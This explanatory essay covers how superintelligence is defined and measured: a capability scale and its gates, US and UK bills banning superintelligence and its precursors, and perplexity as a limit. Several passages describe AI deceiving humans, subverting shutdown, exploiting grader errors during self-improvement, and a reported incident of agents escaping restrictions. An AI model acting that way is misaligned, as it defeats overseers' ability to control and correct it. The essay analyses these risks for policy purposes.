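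The paper requires coverage of 95% of families but also requires the margin in all of them, which makes the 95% figure redundant. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the figure "as a reminder". The choice between requiring the margin in all families and in 95% of them would matter in practice. If a system's true lead corresponded to a margin of 3 in each of 20 families, random error would push a measured margin below 2 about 16% of the time. If the errors were independent, the system would pass in all 20 families in only 3% of test rounds, but in at least 19 (95%) of them in 15% of rounds.

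Testers may compare a system with the best automated systems instead of with the experts. If they do, the bar for superintelligence rises every time a competitor releases a better model. The innovation gate has a similar problem because testers calibrate it to the rates typical of leading systems at the time.

The curvature gate depends on which stretched scale the testers choose. As with Chalmers's comparison with a mouse, that choice can decide whether a system is a superintelligence. Suppose a system's score in one family goes from 0.92 to 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99, with equal spending on each step. On the scale −ln(1 − *C*), each step is 0.69, so improvement is steady and the family passes. Chojecki also allows the logarithm of the odds, ln(*C* ÷ (1 − *C*)). On that scale the steps are 0.74, 0.71 and 0.70, so improvement is slowing.

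The final gate could be the hardest. A software system that barely meets the axis minimums for level 4 has an index of about 0.79 with the default weights. In Chojecki's example of a step, the shortfall from 1 shrinks by a factor of *e*, about 2.72. Two such steps would require the system to reach an index of 0.972. A system with the minimum of 0.9 for sociality, world-model fidelity and economic throughput, and perfect scores on everything else, would reach 0.967 and fail.

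Even a system that passed every gate would have been tested on only a finite set of tasks, while Bostrom's definition covers "virtually all" domains. Chojecki (2025), in *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space*, argues that good results on a well-chosen panel of tests can certify performance on tests outside it. If every possible test lies within a distance δ of one on the panel, and scores on tests that close together differ by at most *L*δ, then a system that clears the threshold on the whole panel can't fall more than 2*L*δ below it on any test. With *L* = 1 and δ = 0.05, the largest possible shortfall is 0.1. But nobody knows *L* for a real system. People would most want the guarantee for a system with a jagged profile, one that is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, but the guarantee is weakest for such a system because its *L* would be large.

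By December, the scale had changed. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) ends it at level 4, which the paper labels "AGI" and also describes as an analogue of "superintelligent" performance. This version has no separate gate for beating teams of experts.

### Reliably better or greatly better

The coverage gate is the part of level 5 that corresponds to Bostrom's "greatly exceeds". For a family of *n* tasks, let *q*(AI) and *q*(experts) be the average quality of the system's and the experts' work. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the difference between them from task to task. The margin is:

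*m* = [*q*(AI) − *q*(experts)] ÷ (*s* ÷ √*n*)

The margin is the size of the lead divided by its standard error, which shows how much the measured lead would vary if the testers drew a different set of tasks. Adding tasks shrinks the standard error, so the margin can grow while the lead stays the same.

| Lead | Spread, *s* | Tasks, *n* | Margin, *m* | Passes if ζ = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 | No |
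| 0.01 | 0.1 | 400 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | No |

The margin measures statistical significance, or how strong the evidence is that a system is better at all. A lead of one percentage point passes if the task family is large enough, while a lead of twenty points can fail in the smallest family the rules allow. The margin therefore captures "reliably exceeds" but not Bostrom's "greatly". AI Futures also counts in standard deviations, but it uses the spread of ability among people, which doesn't shrink when testers add tasks.

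Significance also depends on how testers run the comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. One model needs a lead of about 11 percentage points to be significantly better if testers ignore that both models answered the same questions, but 2 to 4 points is enough if they compare the answers question by question and average over repeated attempts. Chojecki's formula already uses the better method of comparing task by task, but the example shows that a system can pass because the testing was more careful, even if the system is no more capable.

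A careless test can produce a pass too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. A reported margin of 2 should then be between 0.8 and 1.2. The error can be larger when testers treat repeated attempts at one task as separate tasks. According to *evalci* (2026), correcting for this can more than triple the standard error, which would reduce a margin of 6 to below 2.

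Testers could fix the main problem by setting a minimum lead in advance and requiring strong evidence that the system exceeds it. For example, they could subtract two standard errors from the measured lead and require the result to be at least 0.10. A lead of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.02 would pass, because the result is 0.11. A lead of 0.01 would fail no matter how many tasks they added. They could use the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) to work out beforehand how many tasks they need.

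This still wouldn't be enough for tasks that experts do well, because quality is capped at 1. If the experts average 0.95, the largest possible lead is 0.05, even for a system that could solve problems a thousand times harder. If the experts scored perfectly in even one family, no system could reach level 5.

The ceiling can also inflate the margin. Suppose the experts score 0.98 on every task in a family and the system scores 1. The lead is only 0.02, but it never varies, so the standard error is zero and the margin is infinite.

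Harder tasks would leave more room for a system to outperform expert teams. If the teams average 0.3, a system can lead by as much as 0.7, and requiring a large minimum lead becomes something like a test of whether the system "greatly" outperforms them. The other gates can't make up for a weak coverage gate when the upper anchor is an expert team, because a system that only matches that team already gets the full score of 1.

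### The theorem about reaching superintelligence

Chojecki also offers a proof that a level 3 system will become a superintelligence. His theorem states that, under six assumptions, the system reaches level 4 and then level 5 after spending a finite amount of resources, and therefore in a finite time. The assumptions are:

- The rate of self-improvement keeps rising. If κ̄ is this rate, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *R* is the amount spent, then dκ̄/d*R* ≥ *a*(1 − κ̄)^β, where *a* is positive and β is between 0 and 1.
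- Spending never drops below some fixed rate.
- Any axis below its required score rises by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources until it gets there.
- The system continues to pass both closure tests.
- It continues to adopt new tools and revise itself successfully at some positive rate.
- Its margin over experts in each family rises by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources until it reaches ζ.

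Most of the conclusion is already in the assumptions. If planning starts at 0.7 and rises by at least 0.01 per unit of resources, it will reach 0.9 within 20 units. The same arithmetic applies to every other axis and to the margins over experts. But anyone who doubts that a level 3 system will become superintelligent doubts the assumption that its abilities will keep rising at some minimum rate until they pass those of experts.

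The first assumption can't hold indefinitely. With *a* = 0.1, β = 0.5 and a starting rate of 0.5, the inequality forces κ̄ to reach 1 within about 14 units of resources, although its definition keeps it below 1. The ordinary index has the same problem. If κ never falls, an index of 0.6 that rises by 0.01 per unit would have to pass its maximum of 1 after 40 units. The theorem could be repaired by requiring the growth to last only until level 5, but then it would assume that progress doesn't stall before that level.

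Even with that repair, the assumptions don't guarantee that the system passes every gate. A system that adopts one new tool per decade has a positive adoption rate, but that rate might be far too low for an innovation score of 0.8. The assumption about rising self-improvement concerns the overall index, while the curvature gate applies to each family separately. A system could speed up overall because of a few families while slowing down in most of them.

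Chojecki's *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025), published two weeks after the scale, gives a reason to expect stalling. It describes self-improvement as a loop in which a system produces attempts, grades them and updates itself to produce more of what received high grades. Let ρ be the alignment between the system's own grades and the true scores, and let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the amounts of noise in the attempts and the grades, relative to the signal. With *k* standing for the size of each update multiplied by a bound on how sharply the score curves, Chojecki shows that the system can expect to improve if:

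ρ > (*k* ÷ 2) × (ρ² + *n*₁ + *n*₂)

Suppose *k* is 0.2 and both noise terms are 2. When ρ is 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.46 and the condition holds. But a system that optimizes for its own grades may learn to exploit errors in the grading, which lowers ρ. If ρ falls to 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.42, so the condition fails and further improvement is no longer guaranteed. Chojecki concludes that sustained progress requires refreshing the grader from time to time, for example with new human data or a stronger teacher.

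AlphaZero could improve by playing against itself because the rules of Go determine the winner without error. Automatic tests can check some software almost as reliably. A system learning to negotiate treaties or run a company has no comparable check on its results, and level 5 requires it to outperform experts in every family of tasks on the battery.

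## Legal definitions built on dangerous capabilities

The Autonomous AI Scale can classify a system only after someone has built and tested it. A law meant to prevent superintelligence has to tell developers what they may not build before anyone builds it, and precisely enough for a court to imprison violators. Since 2025, lawmakers and campaigners in the United States and Britain have tried several ways to define what is prohibited. Most of their texts describe, at least in part, what a system could do to people and governments.

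### Why the line has to come first

Supporters of early legislation think a mistake could be permanent. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, wants the government to treat superintelligence as a national security threat "while we still have time to act". Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition to the US Congress, credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the argument that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to do anything about it.

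In the petition, he also answers the complaint that the term is too vague by pointing out that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. English courts, for instance, decide whether a doctor or an architect has used "reasonable skill and care", and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* predicts that this standard will evolve as professionals use more AI. But those courts can compare a defendant's work with the ordinary practice of a profession, and no such practice exists for building superintelligence.

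In a House of Lords debate published by Westminster Brief, one speaker compared the problem of defining superintelligence with the rules on embryo research. In the 1980s, a committee led by Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, well before anyone could keep one alive that long. The limit is easy to enforce because it only requires counting days, without settling when an embryo becomes a person, but there is no agreed equivalent for superintelligence.

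Legislators can't rely on the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" either. President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the US standards agency modified later that month, uses the term for the agency's work on research, testing and guidelines. Under that usage, a law that banned superintelligence without defining it might also ban ordinary AI, such as spam filters.

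### The American ban and its six precursors

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced S. 5493 in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill has two definitions of superintelligence, and a system has to meet only one. The first covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance in a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

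Under "match or exceed", a system only has to equal humans. The first definition also requires less breadth than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", and doesn't specify which humans the system must match. On one reading, a system that equals an ordinary adult at many tasks would qualify, although most writers would call it AGI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes something stronger, systems that "surpass human intelligence".

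Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders announced the ban on the day OpenAI released its Astra model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the first definition might already cover a product on the market.

The first definition also includes systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the necessary capabilities. Without this phrase, a developer could avoid the definition by training a model to hide or refuse to use an ability that a customer could restore in an afternoon. The summary doesn't specify how much work counts as easy.

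The bill reaches further through its "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. There are six. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November 2026, quotes the first and mentions hacking as another, and Roll Call reports three more. The sixth is probably the subversion of shutdown commands, which Sanders's Senate office gives as an example of an ability the bill would ban. The list is then:

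- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it;
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions;
- subverting commands to shut down.

Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any one of these characteristics, even if the system never leaves the company that made it. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

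The six characteristics relate to superintelligence in different ways. Automated AI research is a likely cause of it, while skill at deception is more a sign that AI is approaching it. Helping someone design a weapon is dangerous in itself, but it's hard to see how it would lead to superintelligence. "Could lead to" therefore describes only some of the six well, though the sponsors may have good reasons to forbid them all.

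### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition makes no comparison with human cognitive performance. In his speech to Parliament, quoted by Pinsent Masons, Sobel described superintelligent AI as capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting shutdown, but his bill's definition requires none of these properties.

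Below that level, the bill separates three kinds of precursor. Resources are essential inputs, and the minister responsible must include computing power among them. Skills are capabilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. Unlike the American list, the bill treats warning signs and causes separately.

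The bill requires the minister to list four skills and allows more:

- breaking into computer systems and networks;
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts;
- obtaining or controlling enough money to acquire infrastructure, staff or other resources;
- developing or procuring high-risk technology, such as weapons.

The only accelerant the minister must list is automated AI research and development. This accelerant and the four skills closely match five of Bostrom's six superpowers, all except strategizing.

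A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise the skill "independently". It can do so if any human involvement is a formality, if people merely supply resources, access or labour at the system's direction, or if they otherwise lack meaningful control over the important steps. Suppose a system works out how to enter a company's network and tells an employee what to type. The employee only follows directions, so the system has the skill independently. If a security expert instead chooses the target, plans the approach and uses the system to check pieces of code, the expert is in control, and this use doesn't show that the system has the skill independently. Appointing a supervisor doesn't remove a skill if the system is capable of working without one.

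This rule can cover the oracle, which outperforms experts but only answers questions. Under the British bill, the oracle could have all four skills if people carried out its plans step by step. A definition that required autonomy might exclude it.

The British rule leaves out systems that make a human expert more dangerous but can't do the work themselves. A chatbot that saves a weapons designer six months would probably not have the skill the rule describes, but it might well provide the "uplift" that the American bill forbids.

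Developers commit an offence if they intentionally or recklessly work towards a superintelligence. Work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill counts as facilitating one. An improvement is material if an expert in AI evaluation would consider it a meaningful increase. The offence therefore depends on how much a system changes and has no minimum level of ability, so a weak model that becomes somewhat better at hacking could show a material improvement. Ministers could set thresholds for improvement, but courts would treat them only as evidence.

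The rule on automated research is easier to comply with. It applies when an AI system determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A company could stay within the rule by having its researchers approve each stage. If they approved everything without reading it, the company would meet the wording of the rule but not its purpose. The section on skills guards against "nominal or perfunctory" involvement, but the rule on research doesn't include those words.

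Both kinds of offence carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company can face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court must normally order the model's destruction.

### A testing programme, an emergency power and a campaign statement

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill (S. 2938) from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. They could not deploy a system without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. Before deciding on a ban, Congress would use the programme to help judge whether systems could reach superintelligence, exceed human control or threaten humanity's existence. The programme would also prepare options, including nationalization, in case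 superintelligence "seems likely to arise".

The bill's definition of superintelligence also includes the words "match or exceed", but only as one of three conditions that a system must meet together. The system must also be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, and potentially to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. These extra conditions would exclude the oracle. Such gaps matter less in the bill than in a ban, because the duty to submit to testing applies long before anyone has to decide whether a system is superintelligent.

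The British "kill switch" proposal would apply at a later stage than any ban. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they provide, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of network or information systems, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A fairly ordinary AI system could meet these conditions if it helped to disable a power grid.

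ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can threaten national security on its own, escape human control and "upend international stability", and that this could have been the first definition of superintelligence in any law. But the amendment uses this description only in a duty to report on possible causes of emergencies. The duty covers such systems, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". That makes superintelligent systems one example of the category, just as "vehicles, including buses" doesn't mean that every vehicle is a bus.

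The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is much closer to Bostrom's 2014 wording. It describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. "All humans" specifies the comparison group, which Bostrom left open. "Significantly" is as vague as his "greatly", but vagueness matters less in a public statement than in a law with criminal penalties.

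### The five texts compared

| | US ban (S. 5493) | UK security bill | US testing bill (S. 2938) | UK "kill switch" amendment | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Humans, unspecified | None | Humans, unspecified | None | All humans |
| Margin | None | None; the damage must be serious | None | None | "Significantly" |
| Tasks or powers | A broad range of tasks, or disempowering humanity | Overcoming or evading state authorities | Most domains | Compromising security, escaping oversight and upending international stability | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
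| Aggregation rule | Either definition is enough | One way of defeating the authorities is enough | All three conditions | All three powers | Nearly every task |
| Further properties | None | None for superintelligence; independence for precursor skills | Long autonomous work and self-modification | Autonomy | None |
| Who applies it | A new federal department and the courts | Ministers and the courts | Department of Energy | Ministers, in their reports | Nobody |
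| Status in December 2026 | Introduced in September 2026; not law | Introduced in September 2026; not law; the government opposes it | Introduced in September 2025 and sent to committee | No vote in the Commons | Campaign statement without legal force |

Neither ban is likely to become law. In *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, Stan (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the British bill, but the government declined. Parliament had set the second reading for 13 November, but bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. In Washington, Sanders and Casar face a Republican majority and a president who favours rapid AI development. Their bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

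Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three amendments on which the Commons voted on 16 June, and Sobel's kill switch amendment is not among them. Tim Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the Lords as a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

### What the bans would catch by accident

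Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the American bill would outlaw today's AI for what later AI might do. As evidence, he cites the sponsors' press release, which described current models as able to get around restrictions to hack into computers and able to "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursors, and any one precursor is enough for a ban.

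He also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. People could argue about whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but Schlangen replies that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

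A court might read the bill more narrowly than he does. The bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research and development, and a model that writes code and runs experiments while people choose the projects has automated only part of that process. A press release also doesn't settle what a statute means. But the argument about "the process" doesn't apply to the hacking characteristic, and the bill's penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer whose model is good at hacking would be unwise to rely on a narrow reading.

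The other characteristics could cover even more systems if the final text were as brief as the summaries. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and plenty of software updates itself. To exclude such programs, the drafters would need to specify which kinds of deception and self-modification they mean.

The British bill has the same problem with money. An investment fund might use an adaptive trading program that manages millions of pounds without supervision. Because the program controls enough money to buy services and equipment, it seems to have a precursor skill. Read literally, the bill would make it a crime, punishable by life imprisonment, for the fund to set out to improve the program substantially. The fund's lawyers would point to the general definition of a precursor skill, under which greater proficiency must reasonably suggest that superintelligence is near. They would probably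 win, but a fund manager should be able to tell from a criminal law, without going to trial, whether the work is legal.

### What they might miss

A machine could outperform every person at every cognitive task yet run on an isolated computer, obey its operators and work only on mathematics. The Statement on Superintelligence clearly covers such a machine, and so does the first American definition. Under the British bill, the machine is a superintelligence if "can" includes what it could do with access to the outside world, but it is legal if the word covers only the damage it can do from its isolated computer.

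The second reading fits the rest of the bill better. Developers can't defend themselves by showing that they followed a voluntary code meant to limit the risk, which suggests that the drafters didn't want safeguards to make a forbidden system legal. The first reading would also give every developer an easy loophole, since a company could call its system harmless until somebody connected it to the internet.

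A narrow system raises the opposite problem. Suppose a program can do nothing well except find and exploit software flaws, but does this well enough to shut down the networks of the police and the army. Sotos calls such a system a savant. It would be a superintelligence under the British definition, but not under Bostrom's or the Statement's. Under the American bill, it would display a precursor characteristic and might also meet the second definition, since disabling the police is one way to undermine a government.

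This is an advantage of the legal definitions for public safety, because the program could do enormous damage. The drawback is that the word "superintelligence" no longer shows how capable a system is in general. A minister who announced that the police had seized a superintelligence might mean a machine that can outthink humanity or one that can't do simple arithmetic.

The British definition is also limited by geography. It would exclude a system that could topple the government of a small country but couldn't seriously damage British security, even if a company in London had built it. This is an odd gap in a bill that its sponsors see as a first step towards an international agreement. The developer might still violate the rules on precursors.

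### How wide the safety margin should be

The best argument for banning precursors is that nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, so a legislature can't draw the line there. Drink-driving laws deal with a similar uncertainty. The alcohol limit separates safe drivers from dangerous ones only roughly, but it is easy to measure and is set well below the level at which most drivers would crash.

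A simple calculation shows when a wide margin makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *H* the harm from allowing a dangerous system and *B* the benefit lost by banning a harmless one. A ban has the lower expected cost if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as:

*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If the harm would be 999 times the lost benefit, a ban is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds one in a thousand. Someone who thinks superintelligence could end human control of the world will set *H* very high and accept many unnecessary bans.

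The lost benefit depends on the definition, though. Banning one experimental system may sacrifice little, while a definition that covers every leading model would also take away systems that doctors, programmers and scientists already use. Casar has expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs from AI and said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. It is less clear whether his definitions would allow the systems most likely to produce those breakthroughs. The calculation also assumes that a ban prevents the harm. If a developer in another country builds the same system a month later, the ban has achieved much less, which is why both bills direct their governments to seek an international agreement.

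Recent incidents support the sponsors' case. According to Sanders's Senate office, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The incident became known in July 2026. In a British ministerial statement, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) confirmed that agents at several organizations had taken consequential actions their operators never intended. Dangerous abilities can evidently appear in systems that few people would call superintelligent, so a law that covered only systems with superhuman performance at nearly everything would miss them.

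This is also the best answer to Schlangen. The sponsors consider some current systems too dangerous, so they may have intended the definition to cover those systems. But in that case the bill bans certain dangerous AI systems, and calling it a ban on superintelligence misleads people about how much it would forbid. Voters who support a ban on machines that could overthrow the government haven't necessarily agreed to give up the models they already use at work.

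Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement. It could avoid the argument about poker programs, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement much better. Schlangen points out that the present bill uses the phrase only once and never defines it. A narrower law would have to specify what share of the research an AI may do, or how much it may speed up the work.

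Others want to move more cautiously. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The British government acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but insisted that the possibility must be taken seriously. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government is exploring narrower measures against national security risks. These measures could name the hacking or weapons abilities that worry ministers and set a tested limit for each, without using the word "superintelligence".

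## Perplexity as a yardstick for limits on superintelligence

The measures the British government is exploring would need a separate limit for each dangerous ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested that AI companies could limit general ability instead and track it with a single number.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the proposal on November 30 in a post called "People must remain in control of the future". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they set out two principles. Companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can be relative to people, and could loosen them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes a threshold.

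The bills in Congress and Parliament try to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Altman and Brockman would let AI exceed human ability but want companies to agree on how far, which means regulating the margin that Bostrom described only as "greatly". They wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they gave no figure for it. They also didn't say who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to one that didn't.

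The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ", but Bostrom gives the example of an AI with an IQ of 6,455, whose abilities nobody could guess from the score. Perplexity is more useful than IQ only if people know which abilities correspond to which perplexity values.

### Prediction as compression

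OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this yardstick eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. In this process, called pretraining, the model reads text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining.

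Pachocki treats predicting text and compressing it as the same skill, following a theorem by the mathematician Claude Shannon. With an ideal code, storing a token takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. A model that predicts a text well can therefore store it in less space.

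Perplexity is connected to intelligence because some tokens are hard to predict without understanding the text. A reader who can follow a proof can guess its last line much more easily than one who can't. Legg and Hutter's theory similarly links prediction to intelligence, since their ideal agent, AIXI, chooses its actions by predicting what its environment will do.

To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability *p*ᵢ that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens:

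Cross-entropy = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*, with *n* = *N*

Perplexity = *e*^(cross-entropy)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the cross-entropy, which is their average, is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. The perplexity would also be 4 if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

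Cross-entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A cross-entropy of 2.0 nats gives a perplexity of 7.39, and 1.9 nats gives 6.69. A fall of 0.1 nats reduces perplexity by about 9.5%, whatever the starting point.

Researchers usually report the cross-entropy itself, also called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. News reports sometimes drop the "log". For example, Abu-Fadel (2026) gives GPT-4's perplexity as about 0.91 in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*. That figure must be the logarithm, because probabilities can't exceed 1 and perplexity therefore can't fall below 1.

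### What OpenAI's figures show

AI companies rarely publish these numbers, which competitors can use to judge their progress. Pachocki decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this drawback. OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own source code that it had kept out of their training. The abilities in the table come from Pachocki's post, as reported by Abu-Fadel, KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The perplexities follow from the formula, assuming natural logarithms.

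| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities (a forecast) |

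Small differences compound over a long text. Going from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct token only from 37% to 47%, but for a passage of 100 tokens, the better model assigns the correct sequence a probability about 10 billion times higher.

Pachocki mainly argues that this measure has stayed informative while ordinary benchmarks quickly lost their use, as the mathematics part of Hendrycks and colleagues' test did once GPT-5 got full marks. Log-perplexity also has a floor, because part of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable. Nobody knows how low that floor is. For OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but 13% if it is 0.30.

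The table's link between values and abilities is weaker evidence than it appears, because Pachocki matched them after the abilities had emerged. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on the scale. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is a real prediction, but it would be hard to prove wrong because "transformative" is vague.

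Pachocki's own chart also includes a long period in which log-perplexity barely tracked capability. According to the same blog post, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same log-perplexity despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through training after pretraining.

Log-perplexity then began to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the faster rate and more than three years at the slower one.

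The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI's test set was small, and it consisted of code, which recent models see more of in training. The score also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.90 on a file of 1,000 tokens, a total of 900 nats. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens and the model assigns the whole file the same probability, its log-perplexity becomes 1.00. The model is no worse at prediction, but its score has changed by more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if it didn't correct for this, the change could account for part of the flat stretch. Testers can avoid the problem by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens.

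### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised Pachocki for publishing the data and released Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

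First, perplexity misses what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
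| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The losses of GPT-4o and o3 are almost identical, but their scores differ by 22 points. On the public version of the index, the best models have improved by 16.6 points a year, so the gap equals about 16 months of progress if the two versions use the same scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

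A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. This is a serious defect in a safety limit, since a regulator mainly wants an upper bound.

Pachocki had acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's figures therefore count mostly against a limit that uses perplexity alone.

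Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much such a limit would miss. It fits a formula to 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its log-perplexity and release date. Among models with the same log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the pace remained at fixed perplexity (confidence interval 35% to 75%).

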